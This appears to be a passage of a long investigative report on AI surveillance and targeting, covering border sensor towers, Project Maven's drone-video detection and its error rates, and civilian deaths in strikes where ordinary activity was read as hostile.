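Anduril, a defence company that supplies many of the newer towers, said that they give operators "decision points, not noise" (Anduril, 2024). Neither Anduril nor GDIT gives a false positive rate with its claim. In the early pilot, Anduril's towers helped agents catch 55 people in ten weeks, according to a WIRED report cited by 404 Media. Like the arrest total from Myanmar's military, this figure leaves out false alerts, so it doesn't measure the towers' accuracy.

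Government audits have mostly examined cost, schedule and upkeep. The US Government Accountability Office's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the border agency had 830 towers in the field and planned 2,300 by 2034. The tower programme, created in 2022, still had no approved cost, schedule and performance goals. The three key measures in its requirements are detection, availability and data transmission. Unless the detection measure also counts false alerts, a tower could pass all three and still send agents to false alarms caused by cattle.

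Given the agency's earlier record-keeping, its files probably can't be used to work out the rate. A previous GAO audit found that stations in the Rio Grande Valley had credited one kind of fixed tower with helping in about 500 cases between June and December 2016, although the sector had no towers of that kind. A study of surveillance towers, covered by HSToday, recommended more consistent and accurate counts of such "assists" and of the people who get away or turn back.

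The best recent evidence on classification errors is testimony about systems failing to identify people. Current and former agents and officials told O'Donnell and Guo (2026) that algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle. Their investigation for MIT Technology Review, *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, also compared the places where human remains were found with the positions of nearly 600 towers. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), it found that more than 1,050 people died within advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026.

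Earlier towers made the opposite mistake. *A $10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) recounts how their software sent agents after grazing cattle. The two errors are probably linked, because a threshold high enough to stop alerts for cattle will also stop alerts for some people who look like cattle from miles away, such as a tight group bent under loads.

One of the dead, José Morales Bernal, crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024 within range of three Anduril towers. Workers at a landfill saw him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower. Anduril replied that the agency runs the towers after delivery, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed anyone. This is a fair point, since an alert may have gone out with nobody free to answer it, which agents say also happens, and advertised range does not account for gullies and brush. But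 the agency could settle the matter by checking the tower records for each death. According to *Media Monitor*, sources told the reporters it had never done so.

Staffing limits the benefit of any tower, however good its software. On the Canadian border, 77% of the jobs monitoring cameras and sensors were filled at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, and GAO reports that the shortage reduces how much officials can monitor. According to internal memos cited by Government Technology, more than 30% of the camera towers were out of action in 2024. Studies have also found that people walk around towers, so some towers made arrests harder.

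DHS ruled in its inventory of AI systems that a border system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles does not affect people's rights, because an agent reviews its output before acting. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* objects that the system's whole purpose is to start a chain of events that ends in detention. The ruling matters because only systems that affect rights or safety had to follow the government's minimum rules for managing risk.

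The agency may soon use drones to check alerts automatically. Rahman (2026), in *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border*, reports on procurement records for drones that would take off within five minutes of an alert from a tower or sensor, without a person launching them, and look for "items of interest", including vehicles in remote areas. The agency has not decided to buy any. The drones could save patrols many wasted trips, because a close picture would show when cows or thunder had caused an alert. They would help residents less, because a resident driving a back road would look as suspicious from a drone as from a tower.

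### India's smart fence

On India's borders with Pakistan and Bangladesh, armed border troops respond to sensor alerts. The Border Security Force (BSF) opened two pilot stretches of about 5.5 kilometres each near Jammu in September 2018. These link thermal cameras, radar and underground and fibre-optic sensors to a control room. In March 2019 a similar system began operating along 61 kilometres of the Bangladesh border in Assam, where the Brahmaputra's shifting channels make an ordinary fence impractical. Its full name includes "QRT Interception Technique", after the quick reaction team that responds to an alert. The "smart border" that Amit Shah described in June 2026 would extend the approach.

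The fence's location causes false alerts. Along much of the Bangladesh border, it stands about 150 yards inside Indian territory, and Indian farmers pass through its gates at fixed hours to reach fields on the far side. A sensor facing the border will therefore detect people who have every right to be there. A timer like those near San Diego would stop these alerts, but it would also stop alerts for smugglers. The force could match alerts against the register of farmers who went through the gate, if the guard has time to consult it.

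Border guards were killing civilians on the India-Bangladesh border long before the electronic systems arrived. Human Rights Watch reported in 2010 that Indian forces had killed more than 900 Bangladeshis over the previous decade, according to the Bangladeshi group Odhikar. India's Border Security Force (BSF) has often said that its men fired in self-defence. In January 2011 a BSF constable shot Felani Khatun, a 15-year-old Bangladeshi girl, as she climbed the fence on her way home from India. A BSF court acquitted him. AI had no role in the shooting, and it isn't clear that misclassification did either, because he could see a person climbing the fence and seems to have fired for that reason.

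An earlier alert might prevent some deaths at the fence by giving a patrol time to intercept people instead of shooting at them. It might equally send armed men to more harmless people at night. The patrol's orders determine which effect is larger, and better sensors will not change those orders.

### The Gaza perimeter

Israel linked sensors directly to weapons on its perimeter around Gaza. From about 2008, the army installed remote-controlled machine guns in towers along the fence. When a sensor or camera detected movement, a soldier in a control room could turn a camera on the spot and fire the gun. The soldier still made the decision, but had to judge from a screen and could not approach the person to ask questions. Israel completed a rebuilt barrier with radar, cameras and underground sensors in December 2021.

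The army also closed land beside the fence, which changed what an alert meant. The UN's humanitarian office estimated in 2010 that farmers could not safely reach land up to 1,000 or 1,500 metres from the fence, or 17% of Gaza's territory and 35% of its farmland. By its count, Israeli forces had killed 22 civilians and injured 146 while enforcing the restrictions since January 2009. It also said Israel had not told residents exactly where the restricted areas began.

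In a closed zone, an army infers people's status from their location. Because nobody may enter, it can treat anyone it detects there as a threat, which makes even a simple detector seem accurate. The detector's precision still depends on who actually goes in. When the zone includes a third of the farmland and its edge is unmarked, many of those people will be farmers.

The Israeli army has strong reasons to fear missing an attack. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns, and its fighters broke through the fence in many places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people. A commander who remembers that day will accept many false alerts to avoid missing another attack, and the people flagged in Gaza suffer the consequences.

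The ceasefire of October 2025 moved the boundary inward. Israeli troops withdrew to a "yellow line" but still held more than half of Gaza, and Israeli officials warned that soldiers would fire on people who crossed the line. On 17 October, Israeli fire hit a vehicle in the Zeitoun district of Gaza City. Gaza's civil defence agency said the fire killed eleven members of the Abu Shaaban family, seven of them children, who were going to see what remained of their home. The military said that a suspicious vehicle had crossed the line and kept coming after warning shots. It is unknown whether AI played a role. On either account, the soldiers judged the people inside by the vehicle's position and movement, as the ground commander had in Barisha.

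In 2005, a car on a back road in Arizona or Texas could trip a buried sensor. The patrol sent to check would find a local family, and the control room would log the alert as "local traffic". This took about an hour of an agent's time, during which the agent could not look for someone dying of exposure a few miles away. But the family could drive home, because the patrol had checked who was in the car before anyone classified them.

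## Computer vision on drone video

A drone crew several kilometres away cannot stop a car and ask who is in it, and has only the video to go on. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington research institute CSIS. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 so that software could help search the video.

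### From a video frame to a box on the screen

Video is a series of still frames, often 30 a second, and a computer stores each frame as a grid of pixel values. The software passes some or all of the frames to a detector, usually a neural network. A neural network is a program that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn the pixel values into an output.

Engineers train the detector on thousands of frames in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects and labelled each box "person", "truck" or "building". The detector produces its own boxes for the same frames, and a training program adjusts its parameters to bring those boxes closer to the annotators'. One Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book about the project. The detector can only give labels that the annotators used.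 If they labelled men with rifles but never men with spades, it may label a farmer with a spade "person" or "person with rifle", but it cannot label him "person with spade".

For each frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software deletes duplicates and hides every box that scores below a threshold. A score of 0.9 does not mean that the label has a 90% chance of being correct. Networks often give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training images. Even if engineers have adjusted the scores to match how often labels were correct on test video, the scores become inaccurate wherever people are rarer than they were in the test.

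A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. It uses an object's speed to predict its next position, looks for a box near that spot and gives it the same identity number. The software usually waits until an object has appeared in several frames before showing it, which filters out brief false detections. This does not filter out a rock that looks like a crouching man in every frame, and the repeated detections are not independent evidence that the rock is a man. The tracker can also confuse people who pass under trees. If a herder walks under the canopy and another man walks out, the tracker may give the second man the herder's number, and with it whatever the analysts believed about the herder.

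In the last step, Maven Smart System, the platform that the data company Palantir built for the project, displays detections in yellow boxes on the live video. According to CSIS, a user can select a detected target, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same screen. Users are supposed to check the software's labels first.

### What makes detection worse

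A detector needs enough pixels on the object. Suppose a camera 5 kilometres away has a field of view one degree wide, which covers a strip of ground about 87 metres across. If the frame is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 4.5 centimetres, and a person's shoulders span about 11 pixels. A thermal camera usually has fewer pixels. With 640 across the same strip, each covers about 14 centimetres and the shoulders span fewer than four. Doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across the shoulders. The crew can zoom in to recover the lost pixels, but then they see a strip half as wide and miss more of what is happening around the person.

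A drone camera directly overhead shows only a person's head, shoulders and perhaps shadow. A slanted view shows the whole standing figure, but from farther away, and walls and trees can block it. A detector trained on one view may do badly on the other.

Thermal cameras show differences in temperature, so a body stands out clearly on a cool night but can fade into the background on a hot afternoon, when the ground may be as warm as the person's clothes. Sun-warmed rocks and goats also appear as warm shapes. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, an older report by a campaign group, found that thermal sensors often missed entire people. Dust lowers the contrast in both thermal and visible-light images. Tree cover hides parts of the body, so even when the thermal imagers in Jammu's forests detect heat through a gap in the leaves, a detector trained on images of whole people may receive only an arm or a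 back.

Maven's early failures came largely from scenes unlike the training data. In Somalia in 2017, its algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused similar problems.

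Engineers can repair this kind of failure by retraining. In the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, the American targeting cell gathered new satellite pictures and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, according to Manson (Bateman and Manson). Retraining works for tanks because an annotator can recognise a tank in a picture. It would also work for detecting people on a hillside in Kashmir or the shore of Lake Chad, if the army collected video there in every season. It would not teach a detector to recognise insurgents, because an annotator cannot tell by looking at a man on a path whether he is an insurgent.

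### A person, and what the person carries

Armies often treat a weapon as the next best evidence. But a weapon is much smaller than a person and resembles many things that people carry to work.

In the 1950s John Johnson, an American military engineer, measured how much detail observers needed in an image. Converted to pixels, his results imply that an observer has an even chance of noticing an object when about two pixels span its narrow side, and of telling what kind of object it is when about eight do. A person half a metre wide therefore becomes noticeable at 25 centimetres per pixel and recognisable at about 6. Recognising a rifle about 5 centimetres thick takes about 0.6 centimetres per pixel, and at that resolution a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip only 12 metres across. A crew could use that view to inspect a man they had already decided to look at, but not to search a valley.

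Johnson's rule is rough. A rifle's length and the way a man carries it also help to identify it, and software can combine many frames to recover detail missing from any single one. But a herder's staff or a spade is about as long as a rifle, and men carry those over the shoulder too. Thermal video helps least here. A rifle that hasn't been fired recently is close to air temperature, as is a hoe, so either would appear as a cool line across a warm body, if it appeared at all. CorpWatch judged that drone images were too poor to show even a target's sex, let alone his identity. Cameras have improved since then, but recognizing an object still takes as many pixels.

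High scores on many public tests do not show whether a detector can tell a rifle from a spade, because the tests do not include that distinction. VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone images, has ten classes, all of them people or vehicles. HIT-UAV, a collection of thermal images from drones, labels people, bicycles and vehicles. Official descriptions can be just as narrow. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its software can tell "an object from a non-object" with high accuracy. This is a claim about detection, which does not require software to distinguish a farmer from a fighter.

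A fair test would need video of people carrying rifles, staffs, spades, irrigation pipes and bundles of wood, filmed from the heights and angles the army uses. It would also need a separate error rate for tools misclassified as weapons, because thousands of easy detections of empty-handed people could mask that error in an overall accuracy figure.

### What is known of Maven's accuracy

According to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon has kept Maven out of reach of reporters' freedom-of-information requests since soon after the 2018 controversy over Google's part in it. Most published figures about Maven therefore come from officials who spoke to journalists. UAS Vision, a trade site, carried a report on the first trials in the Middle East in December 2017. The software analysed video from a small ScanEagle drone, and its makers sent several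 updates during the trial. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven.

| Where and when | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, first days of the 2017 trial | People, cars and buildings identified correctly about 60% of the time | UAS Vision |
| The same trial, just over a week in | About 80% | UAS Vision |
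| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First models in unfamiliar terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Shabibi |
| 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | Maven about 60%, below 30% in snow; human analysts 84% | Bloomberg |
| Ukraine, long after Maven arrived | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

These numbers measure different things. If more than half of detections were wrong, precision was below 50%. A system that identifies objects correctly 60% of the time may miss the other 40% or mislabel them, and the two errors have different consequences for a civilian. The figure from Ukraine counts false alarms but not the harmless objects the software correctly ignored, so it does not give a false positive rate. None of the figures shows how often Maven labelled a civilian as a fighter.

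The Ukrainian figure still gives an idea of the workload. On its record day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 Maven-assisted "points of interest" to Ukraine. If the software had scanned 1,000 square kilometres that day, an area chosen only for illustration, it would have produced about 10,000 wrong detections at that rate. Even if all 267 points were real targets, fewer than 3% of detections would have been correct before human review. That review is harder in a counterinsurgency, where both correct and wrong detections can show people, than it is for Russian armour, which looks different from a farm cart.

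The comparison with human analysts is out of date, because AI models and Maven's training data have both grown enormously since. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. This shows how fast the system works and how much commanders rely on it, but not how often it is wrong. Progress has also been uneven. In March 2026, Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked on the drones that the Pentagon wants to find and attack targets on their own.

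### The van at Barisha

The best-documented case of a Maven detection that led to civilian casualties is the strike at Barisha in Syria during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

Late on 26 October 2019, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, were driving their friend Barakat Barakat home from the olive press in a van. Most American surveillance was pointed at al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away, and only Maven's software detected the van as it headed south through the village. The ground commander then called in an attack on the van.

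Barakat told NPR that the helicopters arrived suddenly and he did not know what was happening. The first strike did not kill everyone in the van. The men got out, and further strikes hit them outside. Both cousins died. Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

At first the military would not say whether its helicopters had attacked a van. NPR (2019) showed photographs of the shrapnel and wreck to Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon official who had investigated strikes in Syria for the United Nations. He concluded the damage appeared to come from Hydra-70 rockets, which American helicopters fire. President Trump had called the raid "impeccable", and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the troops protected all non-combatants. But Airwars records claims from local sources of up to nine civilian deaths in the whole operation,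 including two women and three children.

CENTCOM then investigated, cleared its troops and classified the men in the van as combatants. In its account to NPR (2020), it offered no evidence that they were combatants or meant to threaten the troops. "It's an investigation of lies," said Majida Qurmo, the widow of one of the cousins. In 2023 NPR reported on military documents that undercut the official account (Finger Lakes Public Radio, *Documents show flaws in Pentagon's claim that U.S. spared civilians*, 2023). The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but never released the results. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm.

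The commander had reason to worry about an unknown vehicle. A van turning towards the compound at 50 kilometres an hour would have covered 300 metres in about 22 seconds, and a vehicle near a raid on the leader of Islamic State might well have carried his guards. But nothing made public shows that anyone knew anything about the men beyond the van's position and movement. Late October is olive harvest season in that part of Syria, when it is normal for a van to come home late from a press. Mistaking ordinary work for hostile behaviour is a common error with or without AI.

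Nobody can know whether a person would have noticed the van later, or whether the commander would then have made the same decision. He had a decision to make because the software detected the van. If nobody had seen it, the men might have driven past.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm overall. Shabibi, working with Airwars, studied this question in Somalia, where the United States brought Maven to Baledogle airbase in December 2017. He compared the alleged American strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The first three rows below come from his investigation, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

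| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, but most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

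The looser rules of 2017 could explain both. Until then, a strike in Somalia generally required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of the country an area of "active hostilities". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive let US Africa Command kill anyone it deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas earlier rules had required a threat to the United States. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors, as Shabibi acknowledges. Anyone would expect such changes to lead to more strikes on less certain targets, even without software.

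The two causes are even harder to separate because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months of strict rules with nine months of loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival would keep the rules more nearly constant, but it would leave few strikes to count.

After Maven arrived, the special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it, and it "may as well have been in a closet", as Kraus quotes from Manson's book. They found it more helpful later, after a contractor worked with them. The strikes in some unknown part of the second period may therefore have had nothing to do with AI. The military does not disclose which strikes used Maven, so each of the 153 is labelled "AI role unknown".

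The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria for including a strike help expose covert American attacks but risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The comparison has at least 104 in four years, so it seems to include deaths that Airwars ties less firmly to the United States. The Airwars page also notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. If reporters recorded deaths more thoroughly in later years, the toll would appear to rise even if the actual number of deaths had not changed.

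The official record undercounts civilian casualties. As late as February 2020, Africa Command had admitted to only two in more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). It is unknown whether AI played a part in that strike. A comparison based on the command's own figures would be almost useless because two deaths are too few to show a trend.

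The gap may also be partly due to chance. The rates of one in seven and one in five correspond to about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the true risk of civilian casualties had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that large would still appear roughly one time in four.

As Shabibi concludes, the comparison therefore gives no support to the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. It also does not show that Maven made them more dangerous, because strikes under the loose rules might have killed even more people without it. With 2.4 times as many strikes, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% just to keep the total at 25.

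### Whether AI vision can spare civilians

One argument for using computer vision is that it could detect civilians whom drone crews miss. For *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), the research organisation CNA reviewed thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out what caused civilian harm and where AI might prevent it. One cause it identified was that civilians in the area of fire went unnoticed. A drone crew about to launch a missile concentrates on the target, while software can search the rest of the frame and does not tire. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* also supports automating the work because labelling imagery by hand leads to burnout and errors from fatigue.

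According to Manson's book, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into the picture 40 seconds earlier. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. During a live raid, the software also detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Both examples are about misses, and neither includes the number of false alarms. A detector that mistakes trees for people, as Maven's did in Afghanistan, will also detect a shepherd very quickly. If it draws boxes around a dozen bushes in every frame, the crew will learn to ignore the boxes, including the one around the shepherd. The shepherd test would be much stronger evidence if the team had run the software on a few hundred strike videos, some with bystanders and some without, and published the rates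 of misses and false alarms.

A Maven team member wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance. According to Kraus, Maven had no part in the strike, so the strike is labelled "AI role absent" with respect to Maven. The team member's claim has some merit, because an Air Force review found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, and a good detector might have drawn the crew's attention to the child. But the crew fired because they believed that the driver, an aid worker, was carrying explosives, and a detector that labelled him "person" would not have corrected that belief.

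Another member of the team, who saw American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The 18th Airborne Corps's figures of 60% and 84% show that it could be worse. Palantir told Shabibi and Airwars that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures for lives saved. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say it will save lives never really explain how.

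Detecting bystanders can answer that complaint, depending on what the crew does with the detections. If a crew must hold fire whenever the software finds an unexpected person near the target, a false detection causes a delay and perhaps the loss of the target, so a low detection threshold makes sense. If the crew uses the same software to look for targets, a false detection can lead to a strike, and so can a correct detection of a van full of farm workers. The software detected both the shepherd and the men at Barisha before people did.

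Armies can use the software to find targets or to detect civilians before a strike, and they have more incentive to use it for finding targets. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to carry out more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. An army that wanted credit for the protective use could record how many launches a detection stopped, how many of the people detected were real, and how many strikes killed someone the software had missed. This would take little work because the system already stores the detection boxes, times and video.

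## Ordinary work that looks hostile from the air

When a detector or a drone crew finds a group of people, someone has to judge who they are, often only from what they are doing. On 28 October 2026, Mali's army cited such behaviour to explain a night strike near the Mauritanian border, saying it had hit terrorists who had gathered under cover and carefully hidden their motorcycles some distance away. In ABC News' *Mali drone strike kills 13 civilians, activists say* (2026), Tilla Ag Zeini of the Kal Akal Association says that the bombs hit two tents at Hassi Laghdaf where Tuareg civilians were asleep, and that the motorcycles belonged to a civilian family. Local sources told Radio France Internationale, in a report republished in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), that six of the 13 dead were children.

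### How behaviour becomes evidence

In pattern-of-life analysis, a crew follows a person or watches a place for hours or days and logs where people sleep, when they move and whom they meet. Analysts compare the log with their idea of normal life in the area and with signs they associate with fighters. A crew that sees a suspect visit a house may also start to suspect and follow the people who leave it. The log can also help protect civilians, because if it shows that a suspect's children leave the house every morning, a commander can wait until they have gone.

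A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches signs of hostile activity. The CIA began making signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas around 2008. *Operational Errors and Civilian Casualties* (Airan, 2025) reports that American strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria often relied on vehicle movements or location patterns rather than dependable informants.

There is a reasonable military case for this. Insurgents wear no uniform, and soldiers in any war fire at enemies whose names they don't know. A crew that watches men launch rockets and follows them down the hill has strong evidence that they are insurgents, because civilians almost never launch rockets. The more common a behavior is among civilians, the weaker it is as evidence.

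A sign changes the odds in the same way as an alert from the phone software. If 80% of fighters and 40% of civilians ride motorcycles, seeing someone on a motorcycle doubles the odds that he is a fighter. In the invented valley, where 5% of adults are fighters, the odds start at 1 to 19. Five independent signs of this strength raise them to 32 to 19, a probability of 63%.

A labourer who has come to pick pine nuts arrives in a truck full of strangers, sleeps on a hillside, lights a fire, sits with other men and moves before dawn, all because of the work. Since these five signs have the same cause, together they are little more evidence than one of them alone, which puts the probability that he is a fighter at about 10%.

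Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because more video of the same camp mostly shows the same signs. In Raqqa, Syria, coalition forces observed a group for six hours and wrongly concluded that they were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. The resulting strike killed at least seven civilians, Airan reports. Whether AI played a role is unknown.

### One behaviour, two readings

| What the crew sees | Hostile reading | Ordinary reading | Case | AI role |
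|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents and fires on a hillside at night | A fighters' camp | Harvest workers resting | Nangarhar, Afghanistan, 2019 | Unknown |
| Digging beside a road | Planting a bomb | Clearing an irrigation ditch | Hypothetical | None |
| Dozens of men sitting together | A meeting of militants | A council or a wedding | Datta Khel, Pakistan, 2011; Bounti, Mali, 2021 | Unknown |
| Figures in the hills after a rocket attack | The attackers | Boys gathering firewood | Kunar, Afghanistan, 2011 | Absent |
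| Figures moving through open country | Taliban | Children herding animals | Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 2013 | Absent |
| Motorcycles parked away from a camp | Fighters hiding | A family's transport | Hassi Laghdaf, Mali, 2026 | Unknown |
| A full vehicle on a remote track | Fighters on the move | A trip to the weekly fair | Tidermène, Mali, 2026 | Unknown |
| A truck carrying barrels of fuel | Supplies for an armed group | Trade | Northern Mali, 2024 | Unknown |
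| Men working at a remote border site | A rebel base | Gold mining | Tinzaouaten, Mali, 2024 | Unknown |
| People on an island that militants control | Fighters regrouping | Fishing | Tilma, Lake Chad, 2024 | Unknown |

The hostile interpretations for Tidermène, the fuel truck, Tinzaouaten and Tilma are guesses at what the attackers thought. In the other real cases, the attacking force or its officials gave a hostile interpretation themselves. Kunar and Uruzgan are labelled "AI role absent" because they happened years before Project Maven began, and NATO blamed its own people for both.

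According to *Karzai Condemns NATO Killing Of Two Boys* (2013), a NATO helicopter crew in Uruzgan killed two boys under seven who were tending livestock and collecting firewood, having mistaken them for Taliban. At Tidermène, a drone strike on 26 June 2026 killed all eight people in a vehicle, three of them teenagers. Many local sources said they were on their way to a weekly fair, Radio France Internationale reported in an article carried by allAfrica. The fuel truck strike is the weakest case. Atlas News' *Malian Drone Strikes Continue to Target Civilians, Tuaregs Proving Elusive* (2024) relies on local sources, who said the strike also hit a pickup driving the other way.

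In Bounti, suspicion spread from two people to a whole group. According to Bellingcat's *France Targeted ‘Terrorists’ with a US-Made Bomb in Mali* (2022), France said that in January 2021 one of its Reaper drones saw two people on a motorbike and followed them to a group of about 40 men. French aircraft then bombed the group, which witnesses said was a wedding party. The UN peacekeeping mission drew on more than 400 interviews and 150 documents and found that the strike had killed 19 civilians, according to TRT World's *Further evidence that French air strikes kill civilians in Mali*. The mission also found that a few suspected militants had been there. France rejected the findings as "unverifiable local testimony" and insisted it had hit an armed group linked to al-Qaeda.

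### Firewood, a mine and a harvest

On 1 March 2011, insurgents fired rockets at an American base in the Pech valley in Kunar province. Troops fired back at the place they judged the rockets had come from, and attack helicopters took over the search. Rubin and Rahimi (2011) reported in The New York Times that the crews found ten boys aged 9 to 15 gathering firewood and killed nine of them, including two sets of brothers. Democracy Now!'s *US apologizes to Afghan people* quotes the survivor, an 11-year-old named Hemad, as saying the helicopters hovered over the boys, climbed away, then came back and shot them "one after another".

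NATO accepted full responsibility within a day. In a statement that Long War Journal (2011) printed in full, it blamed an error in the hand-off between the people who had located the insurgents and the helicopter crews, but didn't say what the error was. A crew told that insurgents are at a location no longer has to judge whether the people it finds there are insurgents.

Just over two weeks later, on 17 March, missiles from an American drone hit a jirga, a council that settles disputes, at Datta Khel in North Waziristan, Pakistan. Local leaders had called it over payments for the right to mine chromite. According to Forensic Architecture's *Drone strikes on a jirga in Datta Khel*, the men were sitting on open ground in two adjacent circles on the second day of the talks. Airwars quotes an American official who said that they were heavily armed and that all of them "acted in a manner consistent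 with A.Q.-linked militants".

The official's evidence also fits a dispute about a mine. Members of the Khassadar, a government police force, were there because the government had become involved, and they carry weapons as part of their job. Some Taliban were there because they ruled the area. The Tech (2011) reported that the Taliban often settled competing claims to mines and taxed the operators. Accounts still differ on whether one of the dead was a militant or the leaseholder of the mine. Pakistan's military commander in the region said his forces had known about the meeting for ten days.

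Estimates of the dead and of their status vary widely:

| Source | Account of the dead |
|---|---|
| US officials, 2012 | About half the number villagers reported |
| Taliban sources | 26 killed, 12 of them Taliban |
| Pakistani intelligence official | 32 people at the meeting, 13 of them Taliban, of whom 11 died |
| Associated Press field research | Only four of those attending seemed to be Taliban |
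| Internal Pakistani record | 41 killed, all feared to be local tribesmen |
| Forensic Architecture | At least 43 civilians killed |

Various sources have identified 33 of the victims as civilians, but the CIA maintained that it had killed no civilians. Nobody outside the agency knows how it chose the target. SKYNET, which scored phone users in Pakistan, dates from about the same period, but it is not known whether AI played a role.

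In September 2019 landowners in the Wazir Tangi area of Nangarhar hired 200 people to harvest pine nuts on mountains largely held by Islamic State. Twelve days before the harvest, village elders wrote to the provincial governor that the workers were coming, so that they would not be mistaken for fighters. The elders also got the consent of the local Islamic State leaders. Dawn's *Letter detailing civilian presence failed to prevent deadly Afghan drone strike* (2019), a Reuters report, says the governor's side gave assurances of safety. On the night of 18 to 19 September, an American drone attacked the workers as they rested beside bonfires and tents.

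The contractor, Aziz Rahman, had heard hours earlier that a drone was over the mountain, and he called Afghanistan's intelligence agency to remind an official that his workers were there. In *Anger grows at civilian deaths by US, Afghan forces* (2019), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, Rahman recalled the official laughing and answering, "Don't worry they are not going to bomb you."

Provincial officials counted 30 dead and 40 injured. The Associated Press reported that 20 workers were killed, and Amnesty International (2019) noted reports ranging from nine to 35. An American spokesman said the strike was meant to destroy Islamic State hideouts, and that early indications suggested members of the group were among those targeted. The United States was running Maven's algorithms in Afghanistan by 2018, but no one has established whether they contributed to the strike.

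The letter could have served as an independent check on the drone video, but no public evidence shows whether it reached the people planning the strike. The elders' talks with Islamic State may have made matters worse, because arranging a safe harvest with the group would have looked like working with it to anyone intercepting calls or watching from above. This is an inference, since the United States did not say what intelligence it used.

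### Mali's drone campaign

Most of the recent cases come from the Sahel and the Horn of Africa, where governments have bought armed drones to fight insurgencies in places they barely control. Mali acquired its first Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in late 2022. Its army broadcasts strike videos on national television and describes the targets as terrorists and their logistics.

In *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026), investigators from Bellingcat, a group that works from public images, and the magazine Jeune Afrique located more than a dozen strikes by matching features in the army's broadcast footage to satellite pictures. They then compared the sites with videos people had filmed on the ground and with reports from medical and human rights groups.

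On 8 July 2025 the army announced that it had destroyed a supply vehicle for terrorists in the town of Zouera, near Timbuktu. Its own footage shows someone walking near the vehicle before the explosion, a neighbouring structure catching fire and several people running away. Satellite images from the next day show a new burn scar. A local video shows human remains inside the burnt structure. Médecins Sans Frontières, whose staff treated five of the wounded, said the strike had hit the market and killed four people, three of them girls.

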